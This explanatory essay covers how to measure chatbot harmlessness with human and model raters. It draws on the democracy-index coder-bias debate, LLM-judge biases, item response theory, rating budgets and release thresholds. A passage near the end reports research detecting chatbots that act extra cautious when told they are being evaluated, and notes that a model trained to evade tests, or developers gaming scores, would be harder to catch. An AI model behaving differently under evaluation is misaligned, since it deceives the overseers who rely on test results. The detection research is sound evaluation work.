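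The table suggests that if two people giving yes-or-no ratings differ only in strictness, the stricter one flags everything the other flags, and more. If each flags something the other passes, at least one of them has made a mistake or they have different concepts. The safety experts in DICES often objected to conversations that the crowd's majority had passed, but seldom passed ones that the majority had flagged. This is close to the pattern that greater strictness would produce, with a few errors added.

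In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater joined two experienced ones and found stigma in 66.7 percent of items, while they found it in 30.0 and 24.7 percent. If all three had judged the same items and differed only in strictness, they would all have flagged the 24.7 percent that the most lenient rater flagged and passed the 33.3 percent that the strictest passed, agreeing unanimously on about 58 percent. They agreed unanimously on 39 percent. Strictness therefore probably explains part of the disagreement. The rest could be due to inexperience or a different idea of stigma, and agreement figures can't show which.

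### A design that would separate the causes

An evaluator who wants to know why raters disagree has to plan for it before collecting ratings. The most important step is to include pairs of answers that rival definitions rank in opposite orders, such as the fast schedule and the refusal, and to have every rater judge all of them. Raters should say which answer in each pair is worse, so that how strict they are doesn't affect the comparison. The evaluator should also repeat some pairs weeks later, with the answers in reverse order, to check whether each rater is consistent.

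Ten such pairs can be enough if raters make few mistakes. Suppose a rater with the typical concept picks the "wrong" answer by mistake 10 percent of the time. The chance that this rater picks it on at least five of the ten pairs is about 1 in 600, while a rater with the opposite ranking and the same error rate would almost certainly pick it that often. If the error rate is 30 percent, the chance for the typical rater rises to 15 percent, and the evaluator needs more pairs. The evaluator can estimate the error rate from the repeats.

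The evaluator can then give everyone the same written definition and have them judge the pairs again. Each cause predicts a different result:

| Cause | Same pairs, weeks later | After everyone gets one definition |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Different choices | Little change, unless the definition makes the task easier |
| Strictness | Same choices as the typical rater | No change in the choices, though scores may move closer |
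| Different concept | Same unusual choices | Choices move towards the typical rater's |
| Steady misreading | Same unusual choices | Choices change if the definition corrects the misreading |

The last two causes still look alike in this table. To separate them, the evaluator can show raters their unusual choices next to the original instructions and ask whether they want to change any. Someone who misread the instructions will usually say so, while someone with a different concept can explain what the definition wrongly leaves out. The evaluator can then test that explanation by editing the answer. If a rater says that a refusal is harmful because it leaves the woman with nowhere to turn, adding a helpline number should lower that rater's score.

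Raters should also state their outlook before they see any answers, as Jafari and colleagues recommend, so that they can't fit it to their scores afterwards. The evaluator needs several raters with each outlook. If five psychiatrists who put safety first ranked the pairs one way, and five who put engagement first ranked them the other way, it would be much harder to attribute the split to individual habits.

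## Whether raters share a bias that averaging cannot remove

Comparing raters with one another can't reveal a mistake that all of them make. Suppose a panel scores how dangerous a schedule for coming off an antidepressant is, and everyone on it falsely believes that withdrawal is always mild. Each person's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the shared belief lowers every score by 0.5 points.

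Adding raters shrinks the standard error of the average, but the shared bias stays where it was:

| Raters | Standard error | Shared bias | Typical total error | Chance that a 95 percent interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 6% |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Almost zero |

The typical total error is √(standard error² + bias²). Going from 5 raters to 500 makes the standard error ten times smaller but cuts the total error by only a quarter. It also makes the margin of error far more misleading, because the interval with 5 raters is usually wide enough to include the true value despite the bias, but with 500 it is too narrow to do so.

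Statistical models of the raters don't remove a shared bias. In V-Dem's model, the chance of each rating depends on the distance between an expert's thresholds, τ, and the true level, z. If a shared bias, b, shifts everyone's perception, that distance becomes τ − (z + b), and the ratings contain information only about the sum of z and b. Because the model assumes that errors average to zero, it would treat that sum as the true level. The bias also wouldn't change agreement figures, because it shifts all raters equally and leaves the differences between them the same.

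Like uniform strictness, a shared bias doesn't change the ranking of chatbots if it affects them all equally. But raters who believe that withdrawal is mild would favor a chatbot that recommends fast schedules over one that recommends slow ones. And if that belief spread among raters between one year's test and the next, a chatbot that hadn't changed would seem to have become safer. Political scientists have been arguing about this last kind of bias since their democracy scores began to fall.

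### Elections and expert scores

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of democratic institutions by the people in power. V-Dem and Freedom House both show a modest decline in the average country's democracy score since the early 2010s or before. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng asked whether the decline came from changes in the countries or changes in how coders judged them.

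Little and Meng gathered indicators that require little judgment. Qualified people with the same information should agree on the winner's share of the vote, for example, but they may well disagree about whether an election was "free and fair". Like Przeworski and his co-authors, Little and Meng put contested elections at the center of their definition of democracy, and reasoned that leaders who were dismantling democracy should be losing fewer elections.

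They found no such trend. Governing parties have lost elections at a fairly steady rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times. They tried to get around it 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear change over the period. Evidence about the press was mixed. The number of journalists in jail for their work rose from about 2000, while murders of journalists fell after about 2008.

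Little and Meng combined 12 of their indicators into an index. In 2020 the index was near its highest level ever, while the expert-based scores had slipped. When countries were weighted by population, the index fell from about 2018, but this depended heavily on India and China.

They offered two explanations for the gap. One is a shock to the information that all coders use, in which case:

change in average score = real change + change in the shared bias

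Newspapers may have covered backsliding more, phones and social media may have made abuses easier to spot, and coders may have raised their standards or carried over worries about their own countries. V-Dem's model assumes that each coder's standards stay constant, so a shared rise in strictness would appear as a loss of democracy. Little and Meng show that mentions of backsliding in the *New York Times* and in academic work rose much more steeply than the scores fell. This is weak evidence of bias, as they partly acknowledge, because real backsliding would also attract coverage.

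The other explanation is that leaders have turned to subtler methods, such as pressure on judges and broadcasters, which experts notice but election statistics do not measure. Little and Meng doubt that this accounts for the whole gap, because leaders who had become better at subtle manipulation should be winning more often. They acknowledge that unpopular leaders might need manipulation just to keep winning as often as their predecessors did, but know of no evidence on this. They conclude that coder bias probably explains at least part of the gap.

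### What V-Dem's tests could detect

V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied in the same special issue of a political science journal with *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They concede the main technical point, that the model probably couldn't correct for the bias if all of a country's experts became stricter about the same years. They doubt that this has happened, partly because experts answer narrow questions with written descriptions for each rating. They also looked for indirect signs of it.

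They reasoned that if pessimism had spread to all experts, scores should have fallen almost everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, the electoral democracy index fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11, and showed no significant change in more than 100. Yearly changes in scores have also not become more similar across countries. This is good evidence against a uniform bias, but weaker evidence against a bias that mainly affects countries in the news or questions that require the most judgment. Indicators of censorship, free expression and the repression of civil society fell most often, while those about elections, such as vote buying, fell least often. Either subtler attacks on democracy or a bias that is larger for vaguer questions would produce that pattern.

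Experts can also revise their old scores when they submit new ones. Knutsen and colleagues expected experts who had grown more pessimistic to lower their scores for earlier years too. Fewer than 1.4 percent of experts changed their earlier scores on any of the 23 indicators examined, and those who did were not consistently more negative. But people rarely revisit old work, and an expert whose standards had risen might apply the new standards only to new years.

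V-Dem's vignettes could reveal some changes in standards if the same experts scored them again every few years. But the vignettes describe imaginary countries, so an expert who relied too much on alarming headlines to judge a real government might still give the vignettes the same scores as before.

Knutsen and colleagues also criticized Little and Meng's alternative index. It gave China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, because only four of the 12 indicators had data for China and all four were easy to satisfy. Turkey's best year was 1980, when the army seized power. One of the scales gives full marks to any country whose largest party holds less than 75 percent of the seats. Data were also missing more often for countries that were becoming less democratic. Little and Meng had warned against using the index to score individual countries,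 but missing data and low standards can also distort a world average.

Observable indicators involve judgment too. When two coders worked separately on one of the election datasets that Little and Meng used, they agreed on 83 percent of cases on average, and on as few as 58 percent for some questions. Repeatable measures can also be wrong. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of counting a country as democratic if its official name contains the word, which would include North Korea.

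### Whether pessimists volunteer

Shared bias could also come from recruitment, if the experts most worried about democracy are the ones who agree to rate it. Bright Line Watch, which monitors threats to American democracy, regularly surveys political scientists at American universities, and some of its members used the results to test this idea. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues found that people who had answered many of the surveys rated American democracy no lower than those who had answered only one. Experts who tweeted about American democracy at least weekly gave it 66 out of 100, compared with 65 from those who didn't use Twitter and 68 from those who used it but didn't tweet regularly about the subject.

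They also asked 544 political scientists about V-Dem. Those V-Dem had invited to code gave 12 of 13 countries higher average ratings than the others did, and those who had coded or were willing to do so gave all 13 higher ratings. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but they point the opposite way from the pessimism hypothesis. Experts also rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the general public did.

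These results make it unlikely that V-Dem's coders are gloomier than their colleagues. They don't show whether political scientists as a whole have become too gloomy, because if the whole discipline had shifted together, the coders would still match their colleagues. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their surveys began only in 2017, after the supposed bias had begun.

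### Predicting new scores from old standards

In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable facts to predict existing democracy scores, rather than averaging the facts. They trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on 26 indicators such as parties' vote shares, suffrage and changes of government. The training data ended in 1999, before anyone talked much about backsliding. They then fed in the facts for later years to estimate the scores each index would have given if its coders had kept their old standards.

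| Index | Recorded, 2012 | Predicted, 2012 | Recorded, latest year | Predicted, latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem electoral democracy | 0.531 | 0.533 | 0.494 (2022) | 0.542 (2022) |
| Polity | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.705 (2018) | 0.705 (2018) |
| Freedom House | 0.565 | 0.633 | 0.526 (2022) | 0.641 (2022) |

The predictions for V-Dem never differ from the recorded average by more than 0.048, and most of the recorded values fall within the margin of error. Freedom House's scores diverge from the predictions after 2005, around the time it hired more analysts, reworded some questions and began to publish more detailed scores. Weitzel and colleagues think such changes probably explain the gap, and conclude that Freedom House is probably not a reliable guide to change over time.

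Two of the four researchers also signed V-Dem's reply, but their results do not fully support V-Dem. The recorded V-Dem average fell by 0.037 from its 2012 peak, while the predicted average kept rising until 2017 and then fell by 0.011. Weitzel and colleagues suggest that "stasis" may describe the period better than backsliding.

As they explain, the method tests whether an index has stayed consistent, not whether it was right to begin with. It also can't identify the cause of a gap. Countries such as Hungary, India and Turkey did better in the predictions than in V-Dem's scores, which could mean that experts had become too harsh or that governments there had found ways to weaken democracy that the 26 indicators don't record. Weitzel and colleagues reply that a serious loss of press freedom should eventually help the ruling party in elections and so affect the indicators. Little and Meng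 make much the same argument about subtle manipulation.

### Little and Meng's response

By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed on more than their articles' titles suggest. Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, note that none of the replies disputed their finding that electoral competition had held steady. They accept that they might have found substantial backsliding with better data on civil liberties, but they ask why leaders who have weakened people's rights aren't staying in power longer.

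They praise the tests for bias but say that none covers the kind they proposed, a change over time that affects all coders. They compare the problem to inferring causes from observational data, where a researcher can control for many variables and still miss the one that matters. They also note that researchers announced a global decline based on changes too small to pass the significance tests political scientists normally apply.

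A small shared bias could produce such changes. Little and Meng calculate that wrongly marking down 10 countries out of 200 by a fifth of the scale would lower the world average by 0.01. By the same arithmetic, the whole fall of 0.037 in V-Dem's index would require about 37 such countries, or a shift of under 4 percent of the scale in every country. On a question rated from 0 to 4, a shift of that size occurs if about one expert in seven chooses the next rating down, which would be very hard to notice in any one country.

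### An experiment on 334 experts

The most direct test came a year later, when V-Dem's researchers added a short survey to the 2024 coding round. They published their plans for most of the analyses in advance. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that 88 percent of the 334 participating experts thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Experts who were gloomier about the world also tended to be gloomier about the country they knew best.

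That correlation could run in either direction, since an expert who watches one democracy decay may assume that others are decaying too. The researchers therefore randomized the order of the questions. About half of the experts had to think about global democracy before they judged recent trends in their own country, and the rest judged their own country first. For comparison, everyone also judged whether restaurants in that country had got better or worse. On the scale used here, 0 means a substantial decline, 0.5 no change and 1 a substantial improvement.

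| Trend in the expert's country | Own country first | Global democracy first | Difference | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 | −0.11 to 0.02 |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.02 |

Thinking about global democracy made the experts significantly more negative about restaurants but not about democracy. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep the world's troubles from affecting their judgments about their own subject.

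The data don't strongly support that conclusion. The two effects do not differ significantly (the gap is 0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.12), so the experiment doesn't show that experts resist pessimism better when they judge democracy than when they judge restaurants. It was also too small to detect modest effects reliably. It would have detected a true effect of 0.05 on democracy only 34 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for an effect of 0.10.

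Meng raised a deeper problem with the design to the researchers. The question about global democracy only reminded the experts of what they already knew. If years of news coverage had already made all of them more pessimistic, both groups would have the same bias, and comparing them would measure only the added effect of the reminder. The restaurant result shows that the reminder had an effect, but not how much the coverage had already affected the experts.

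Marquardt and colleagues also compared the answers with how each expert's V-Dem ratings had changed between 2012 and 2023. They put every rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared experts on the same country. For the indicators in the liberal democracy index, moving from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic view of one's own country was associated with a rating change 0.16 more positive. The figure was 0.09 for views of past global trends and 0.05 for expectations about the world's future. Experts' ratings therefore followed their views of the country more closely than their views of the world, as they should.

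The researchers call the role of global pessimism minor at most, because differences between countries and between indicators are much larger. This is reassuring when judging what happened in one country, but in a world average those larger differences mostly cancel and a small shift in one direction does not. The experts' average view of global trends was 0.18. If they had all held the neutral view, 0.5, and if the whole correlation were bias, the average change in their ratings would have been about 0.03 higher (0.09 × 0.32). The actual average change was −0.03, so a bias that is minor for each rating could be as large as the disputed trend. This calculation doesn't show that bias caused the decline, because some or all of the correlation may reflect differences in what experts know rather than bias.

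Only about a fifth of the 1,681 eligible experts took the survey. Those who did were no more likely than the rest to cover a backsliding country, and the two groups' past ratings showed no clear difference in trend. Experts without a doctorate took part less often. These checks make a badly skewed sample less likely, but they concern what the experts had coded. Those who volunteered for a survey about democracy could also differ in mood.

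AI evaluators can test for rater bias by mixing old chatbot answers into each new batch, with the dates and model names removed. V-Dem cannot do this because its experts always know which country and year they are rating. But the test detects only biases that change. If raters held the same false belief about withdrawal in both years, it would lower both sets of scores and go undetected.

### Objectivity as coherence

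The philosopher Sharon Crasnow thinks Little and Meng's contrast between expert opinion and objective facts is misleading. Her paper *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (2025) distinguishes three things that people may call objective: a person who sets feelings aside, a procedure that reliably limits error, and an account that gets its subject right. Little and Meng's worry about coders concerns the person, and V-Dem responds with procedures. Neither an objective person nor an objective procedure guarantees that a measure gets democracy right, and Crasnow argues that no set of privileged facts can establish this either, because people dispute what democracy is.

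She proposes that a measure is objective when its use coheres with scientific practice as a whole, including theories of democracy, research findings and the purposes for which people need the measure. She bases this on the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer. Scientists used the unreliable sensation of heat to build rough instruments, then used the instruments to correct the sensation. In political science, the finding that democracies don't go to war with each other could constrain a measure. If a new index classified two warring countries as democracies, its makers would have to give their colleagues a good explanation.

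Coherence is a reasonable test for gross errors. An index that gives China full marks in 1989 conflicts with nearly everything else political scientists believe, so they are right to distrust it. The test is much less useful against the bias that Little and Meng describe. Lowering every country's score by 0.04 would barely change the relationship between democracy scores and which countries fight each other. If researchers, journalists and coders all became too pessimistic together, the biased scores would fit the resulting theories and findings better than accurate scores would. A faulty thermometer eventually gives results that clash with other measurements because physical laws connect temperature to pressure and volume, but Crasnow acknowledges that no such laws exist for democracy.

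Her account does better if coherence has to include evidence that the coders didn't produce. The gap between election results and expert scores is then a failure of coherence that needs explaining, and Little and Meng helped political science by pointing it out. She says that her argument neither vindicates V-Dem nor shows whether democracy is eroding.

She also discusses values, which she thinks the talk of objective indicators obscures. At a conference panel, one participant noted that autocratic rulers had cited Little and Meng's work as evidence that people exaggerate backsliding. That is a reason to state findings carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the coders were biased. Letting the uses of a harmlessness score influence how raters assign it would add a shared bias.

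For harmlessness, external findings that could play the part of the peace between democracies hardly exist yet.

### Nine models on a human scale

Evaluators increasingly use language models as raters, and shared bias is a particular worry with them because they learn from overlapping text and their developers train them for similar purposes. If n raters' errors have a correlation of r with each other, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent raters:

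effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, nine models are worth 1.8 independent ones, and 900 models are worth just under two.

Sachdeva and Boudol compared models with people on the hate speech corpus, whose makers had already used a Rasch model to place comments and questions on a common scale. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the same ten questions about 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people. The researchers fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated how severe a rater each model was.

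As in the original project, a rater with high severity sees hate less readily. All nine models had lower severity than the median person, so they saw hate more readily, and any average of the nine would too. In a larger set of 33 models, severity tended to rise with scores on a general index of capability (a correlation of 0.52), so more capable models generally flagged comments less readily.

Whether this is a bias depends on what the ratings are for. The median crowdworker's rating is a reference point, not the truth, and the models may have detected things that people missed. But an evaluator who replaced human raters with these models and kept the same cutoff would flag more comments, and could not see this change by checking whether the models agree with each other.

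The difference varied by question, so subtracting a constant from each model's scores would not remove it. Compared with their own general severity, all nine models were especially likely to answer yes when asked directly whether a comment was hate speech. They were generally less likely to answer that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol looked at the largest disagreements and concluded that the models interpret the extreme questions more literally than people do, but apply the label "hate speech" more broadly.

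The target of a comment also mattered. On a larger set of 5,990 comments, all nine models were more likely than expected to label comments about Muslims as hateful, and most were less likely than expected to label comments about gay people that way. Adding a tenth model with the same tendencies would not correct either pattern. The comparison can't show whether the models or the human raters misjudged these comments.

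An evaluator can detect some shared biases without any human ratings by asking the questions in both orders. When the researchers reversed the order, so that genocide came first and general sentiment last, most models became less likely to flag content. The change was statistically significant only for the four least capable models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the most affected of these, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers fell by almost half.

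### High agreement on a broken scale

Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the models' ratings alone. The comments' scores on it had a rank correlation of 0.916 with their scores on the human scale, so the models can nearly replace people for ranking comments from least to most hateful. But, as with democracy indices, a high correlation does not rule out a shift in every score or a consistent error about a small group of comments.

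On several questions, the answer categories didn't work as a scale. In a Rasch model, each step up should require a more hateful comment than the one before, so "strongly agree" should be harder to reach than "agree". Suppose a question has three answers and a comment is equally likely to get the lowest and the highest. If the two steps are in the right order, at −1 and +1, the rater picks the middle answer 58 percent of the time. If they are reversed, she picks it only 16 percent of the time, and the middle answer is never the most likely one for any comment.

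For the models, the steps on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide followed no consistent order. Yet the models agreed well with each other on most questions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 for violence. Raters who all skip the middle answers in the same way will agree, so agreement can't show that a five-point scale measures five distinct levels.

Human answers about genocide in the corpus had the same problem, so the five categories were merged into two. The evaluator can also fix it by merging categories until each step is harder than the last. The agreement figure alone would not have revealed the need to do this.

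### Which cases the judges find hard

Evaluators who use several models often treat disagreement between them as a sign that a person should review the case. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested whether models and people have trouble with the same cases. They had 17 small open-weight models score 1,600 news summaries for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Eight people had already scored the same summaries.

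They fitted one Rasch model to the human scores and another to the models' scores. Severity again means reluctance to give high scores, but here a high score indicates a good summary, so a severe rater is a harsh one.

Cong and colleagues calculated an expected score from each summary's quality, each rater's severity and each criterion's strictness, then measured how far the actual scores were from the expected ones. A large average gap means that a group of raters found a summary hard to judge consistently. The rank correlation between the models' and the people's estimates was 0.371 for quality but only 0.089 for difficulty. When the comparison included only the larger models and the three expert raters, the correlation for quality rose to 0.688, but the correlation for difficulty was still only 0.092.

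Part of the low figure must be noise, because an average gap based on three or eight people is a rough measure of difficulty. But noise doesn't easily explain the consistent differences between criteria. Cong and colleagues called a case hard for a group if its gap was above that group's median. By this standard, 75 percent of the judgments about factual consistency were hard for the models and 51 percent for people. For coherence, 35 percent were hard for the models and 57 percent for people. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so stronger judges might do better, particularly at checking facts.

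The coherence result matters most for a disputed trait, because it shows that models can rate consistently where people do not. A panel of models might agree that refusing to discuss the antidepressant was harmless while half of the public thought it harmful. An evaluator who sent people only the answers the models disagreed on would miss this split in public opinion. She might find it if she also sent people a random sample of the answers the models agreed on.

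## What each practice costs and which evaluations it suits

Political scientists can't freely choose who rates what. Most V-Dem experts rate only one country, as Pemstein and colleagues explain, which is why V-Dem relies on vignettes and bridge coders. Someone evaluating chatbots can give any answer to any rater. They can also hide which model wrote it, shuffle the order of the answers, and send the same answer to the same rater again a month later. If 100 people each score a random mix of answers from two chatbots, strict and lenient raters will affect both chatbots' scores about equally, so a plain average will handle much of the difference between raters that V-Dem's model corrects for.

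She can also question the chatbot again, whereas nobody can observe Botswana in 1994 again. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that people may remember a test question, while a fixed model can answer it in a new session without remembering it. Repeating a question makes one model's score less noisy, but it doesn't add a second model to the sample.

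In other ways, chatbots are harder to rate than countries. Developers replace them within months, so a careful study that takes a year may describe a product that nobody uses any more. A developer can also raise a chatbot's score by training it on prompts like those in the test, and no government can raise its democracy score so easily. The company has a strong reason to do this, because a model's release may depend on its harmlessness score.

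### How to spend 15,000 ratings

Suppose an evaluator can afford 15,000 ratings of harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings of the same answer have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the answers' true averages have a standard deviation of 20. If she collects K independent ratings for each of N answers, the standard errors are:

one answer's average = 25/√K

the chatbot's average = √(20²/N + 25²/(N × K))

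The last column below shows how far apart two chatbots' averages must be for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level, if each chatbot gets 15,000 ratings on its own set of prompts.

| Design | Standard error for one answer | Standard error for the chatbot | Clear difference between two chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 answers, 100 raters each | 2.5 | 1.65 | 4.6 |
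| 3,000 answers, 5 raters each | 11.2 | 0.42 | 1.2 |

With 100 raters per answer, the evaluator can see whether people are split over a refusal. Five raters are too few to show this, but the same total number of ratings then covers 20 times as many prompts, so she learns far more about the chatbot as a whole. If she is comparing two chatbots, giving both the same prompts lets her detect even smaller differences, since a difficult prompt tends to raise both scores.

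The standard errors in the table are too small if the same few people rate everything. Suppose the standard deviation of 25 points combines 15 points from lasting differences in raters' strictness with 20 from everything else (15² + 20² = 25²). If five people rated all 3,000 answers, differences in strictness alone would give the chatbot's average a standard error of 15/√5, or 6.7 points, which is 16 times the figure in the table. To reduce this error, the evaluator can spread the answers over many raters or, when comparing two chatbots, have the same people rate both. Neither step removes a bias that the raters share from a chatbot's score.

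Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, explains how to use a pilot study to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from models, prompts, raters and their interactions. The evaluator can then decide whether to pay for more prompts or more raters. For example, extra prompts are a waste of money if most of the noise comes from differences in how strict the five raters are.

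### Hours and dollars

Published figures on the cost of ratings are scarce. *The Hidden Ops Org Behind Your Evals* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post, puts a rater's output at roughly 250 comparisons in an eight-hour shift. At that speed, 15,000 ratings would take 480 hours. At assumed wages, they would cost $7,200 with raters paid $15 an hour and $96,000 with psychiatrists paid $200 an hour. The same post reports that GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, cost over $120,000 to assemble, and that HLE, another expert-level test, had a budget of about $500,000 for its questions.

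Experts also need time to prepare. The three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* together spent about seven and a half hours on the calibration session and the interviews alone.

The four practices use this budget differently. Fixing a definition means writing guidelines and training raters before the first rating. Scoring components adds questions, though a rater who has already read an answer can score several components at once. Correcting for raters requires them to rate some of the same answers. If every tenth rating goes to a shared reference answer, 1,500 of the 15,000 ratings go towards checking the raters instead of the chatbot. Reporting disagreement costs the most per answer, at about $48 for 100 ordinary raters compared with $2.40 for five.

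### When five raters are too few

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) traces the habit of collecting three to five ratings per item to research on training models, which has different needs from testing them. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common tests.

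They fitted statistical models to seven sets of human ratings, including the toxicity ratings of online comments that Mishra and colleagues analyzed. They then simulated a panel of people and two AI systems that try to reproduce the panel's ratings. One system's responses followed the same pattern as the people's, while the other's contained added errors. They asked how many items and responses a researcher would need to show that the first system was better. Most of the estimates came from 10,000 simulated repetitions.

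Evaluators can compare the systems by average error, the typical distance between a system's rating and the panel's average. On this measure, Homan, Korn and colleagues needed at least 25 raters per item even with 1,000 items, and they conclude that a reliable comparison may take 25,000 to 50,000 ratings in total. For a fixed total, it could help to collect as many as 100 ratings per item. But when they counted only which system came closer to the panel on each item, adding items helped more than adding raters.

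In the table above, many answers with five raters each gave the more precise average for a chatbot. Random errors cancel in a plain average like that one, but not in an average of distances. Suppose one automatic judge always predicts people's true average rating, and another is always 5 points too high. With five raters per item, the panel's average is so noisy that the perfect judge appears to be off by 8.9 points and the other by 9.8. With 100 raters, they appear to be off by 2.0 and 5.0, so the second design gives stronger evidence of which judge is better, even though it covers only 150 items. A developer choosing an automatic judge of harmlessness therefore needs many raters per item, while a buyer comparing two chatbots' average harmfulness needs many prompts.

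The simulations have two limitations that affect the budget. They treat every rating as coming from a different person, so they leave out lasting differences in strictness between raters. They also increase the number of AI responses along with the number of human ratings, so some of the improvement comes from querying the systems more often, which is much cheaper than hiring people.

Pandita and colleagues ran a follow-up with categorical ratings, such as "safe" and "unsafe", using five datasets, budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, and between 1 and 500 ratings per item. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough under at least one way of comparing the systems, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend using more items to test whether a system matches the majority vote, and more raters to test whether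 it captures the range of opinion.

The total of 1,000 is encouraging, but it applies to the most favorable measure for each dataset. The two systems also differed noticeably, since random noise made up 10 to 40 percent of the worse one's response pattern. Halving the difference an evaluator wants to detect typically quadruples the ratings she needs.

### How many models a trait estimate needs

Item response theory can shorten a benchmark, but it requires results from many test-takers to estimate how difficult each prompt is and how well that prompt distinguishes between them. While a school exam may have thousands of test-takers, an AI benchmark may have a few dozen, many of them closely related models.

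Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much this matters. They took realistic prompts and spreads of ability from six widely used benchmarks, simulated results under three common item response models, and tried to recover the true values with four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle the size, but they sometimes gave unreliable rankings and unreliable estimates for individual prompts when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

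Real safety benchmarks show the same weakness. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. They split the models in half, used one half to find the 25 prompts that separated models most sharply, and checked those prompts on the other half. With ordinary fitting, the prompts kept only 28 percent of their estimated sharpness on AdvBench and 38 percent on HarmBench. Adding priors that pull extreme estimates towards more typical values raised these figures to 68 and 76 percent. An evaluator who used her software's default settings could therefore pick prompts that looked good mostly by luck.

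Small leaderboards may also fail to show which of two models is better. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) calculated the probability that one model was really better than another for pairs of models on a standard leaderboard of 12, and found a clear difference in only a small fraction of the pairs.

These practices are seldom too expensive to use. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used about 280 hours of processing on powerful graphics chips to collect chatbots' answers, and less than one hour on an ordinary processor to fit 159 item response models to them.

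These findings concern statistical models that treat chatbots as the test-takers, and an evaluator can't create more independent frontier models if her estimates are unstable. If she instead wants to correct for strict and lenient raters, as V-Dem does, she can hire more raters.

### A threshold for release

When a score decides whether a company may release a chatbot, the developer and the public should be able to work out why the chatbot passed or failed. A written definition with a separate limit for each component suits these decisions best. For example, a chatbot might pass only if it gives no working instructions for listed weapons in 3,000 answers and needlessly refuses no more than 5 percent of safe requests. Because each limit applies separately, a chatbot that gives weapons instructions fails even if it answers questions about antidepressants helpfully.

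Finding rare failures requires many prompts. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 answers has a 74 percent chance of answering 300 prompts without a failure, but only a 5 percent chance of answering 3,000 without one. An automatic judge can read all 3,000 answers. If it raises false alarms on 2 percent of them, people will have to review about 60 answers, which would take five raters about ten hours in total. They should also check a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, since a missed violation could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

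Most of the delay comes before the test, while people argue about the definition and write the guidelines. Gaming is a bigger problem than delay. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* treats evaluation as a game in which developers respond to whatever the evaluator announces. One defense it covers is hiding the prompts, as AILuminate does.

An estimated trait is a poor basis for a threshold because the score is hard to explain to a company whose model fails. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with the same number of correct answers can get different ability scores. Suppose Chatbots A and B each fail one prompt out of 100. A will get the higher score if the prompt it failed separates models less sharply than the one B failed. This is true even if A gave instructions for making a nerve agent and B gave song lyrics, because how sharply a prompt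 separates models has nothing to do with how much harm an answer could do.

Item response theory is more useful for checking whether a chatbot behaved normally during the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told chatbots they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then looked for improbable patterns, such as failing easy prompts while passing hard ones. With a cutoff that also flagged 10 percent of ordinary models, they caught 90 percent of the runs in which a chatbot was extra cautious only about its weakest category of harm, but only 35 percent of those in which it was extra cautious about everything.

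Comparing each chatbot's score with its earlier one caught most of the rest, but a model awaiting its first release may not have an earlier score. The chatbots were following an instruction, whereas a model trained to evade the test might be much harder to catch.

Evaluators should consider a panel's disagreement when they set a threshold, and they should set it before the test begins. A regulator could ask 100 people about a few dozen borderline answers, publish the results, and then decide what share of objectors makes an answer unacceptable. If she decides after seeing the chatbot's results, the developer can fairly accuse her of choosing the rule to get the outcome she wanted.

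### A comparison of models

The wide design, which uses thousands of prompts, a few raters for each answer, and hidden chatbot names, suits a hospital choosing between two chatbots. The hospital needs to treat both chatbots alike and score the behaviors it cares about, but it doesn't need a definition of harmlessness that everyone accepts. At $15 an hour, 15,000 ratings for each chatbot would cost $14,400 in total.

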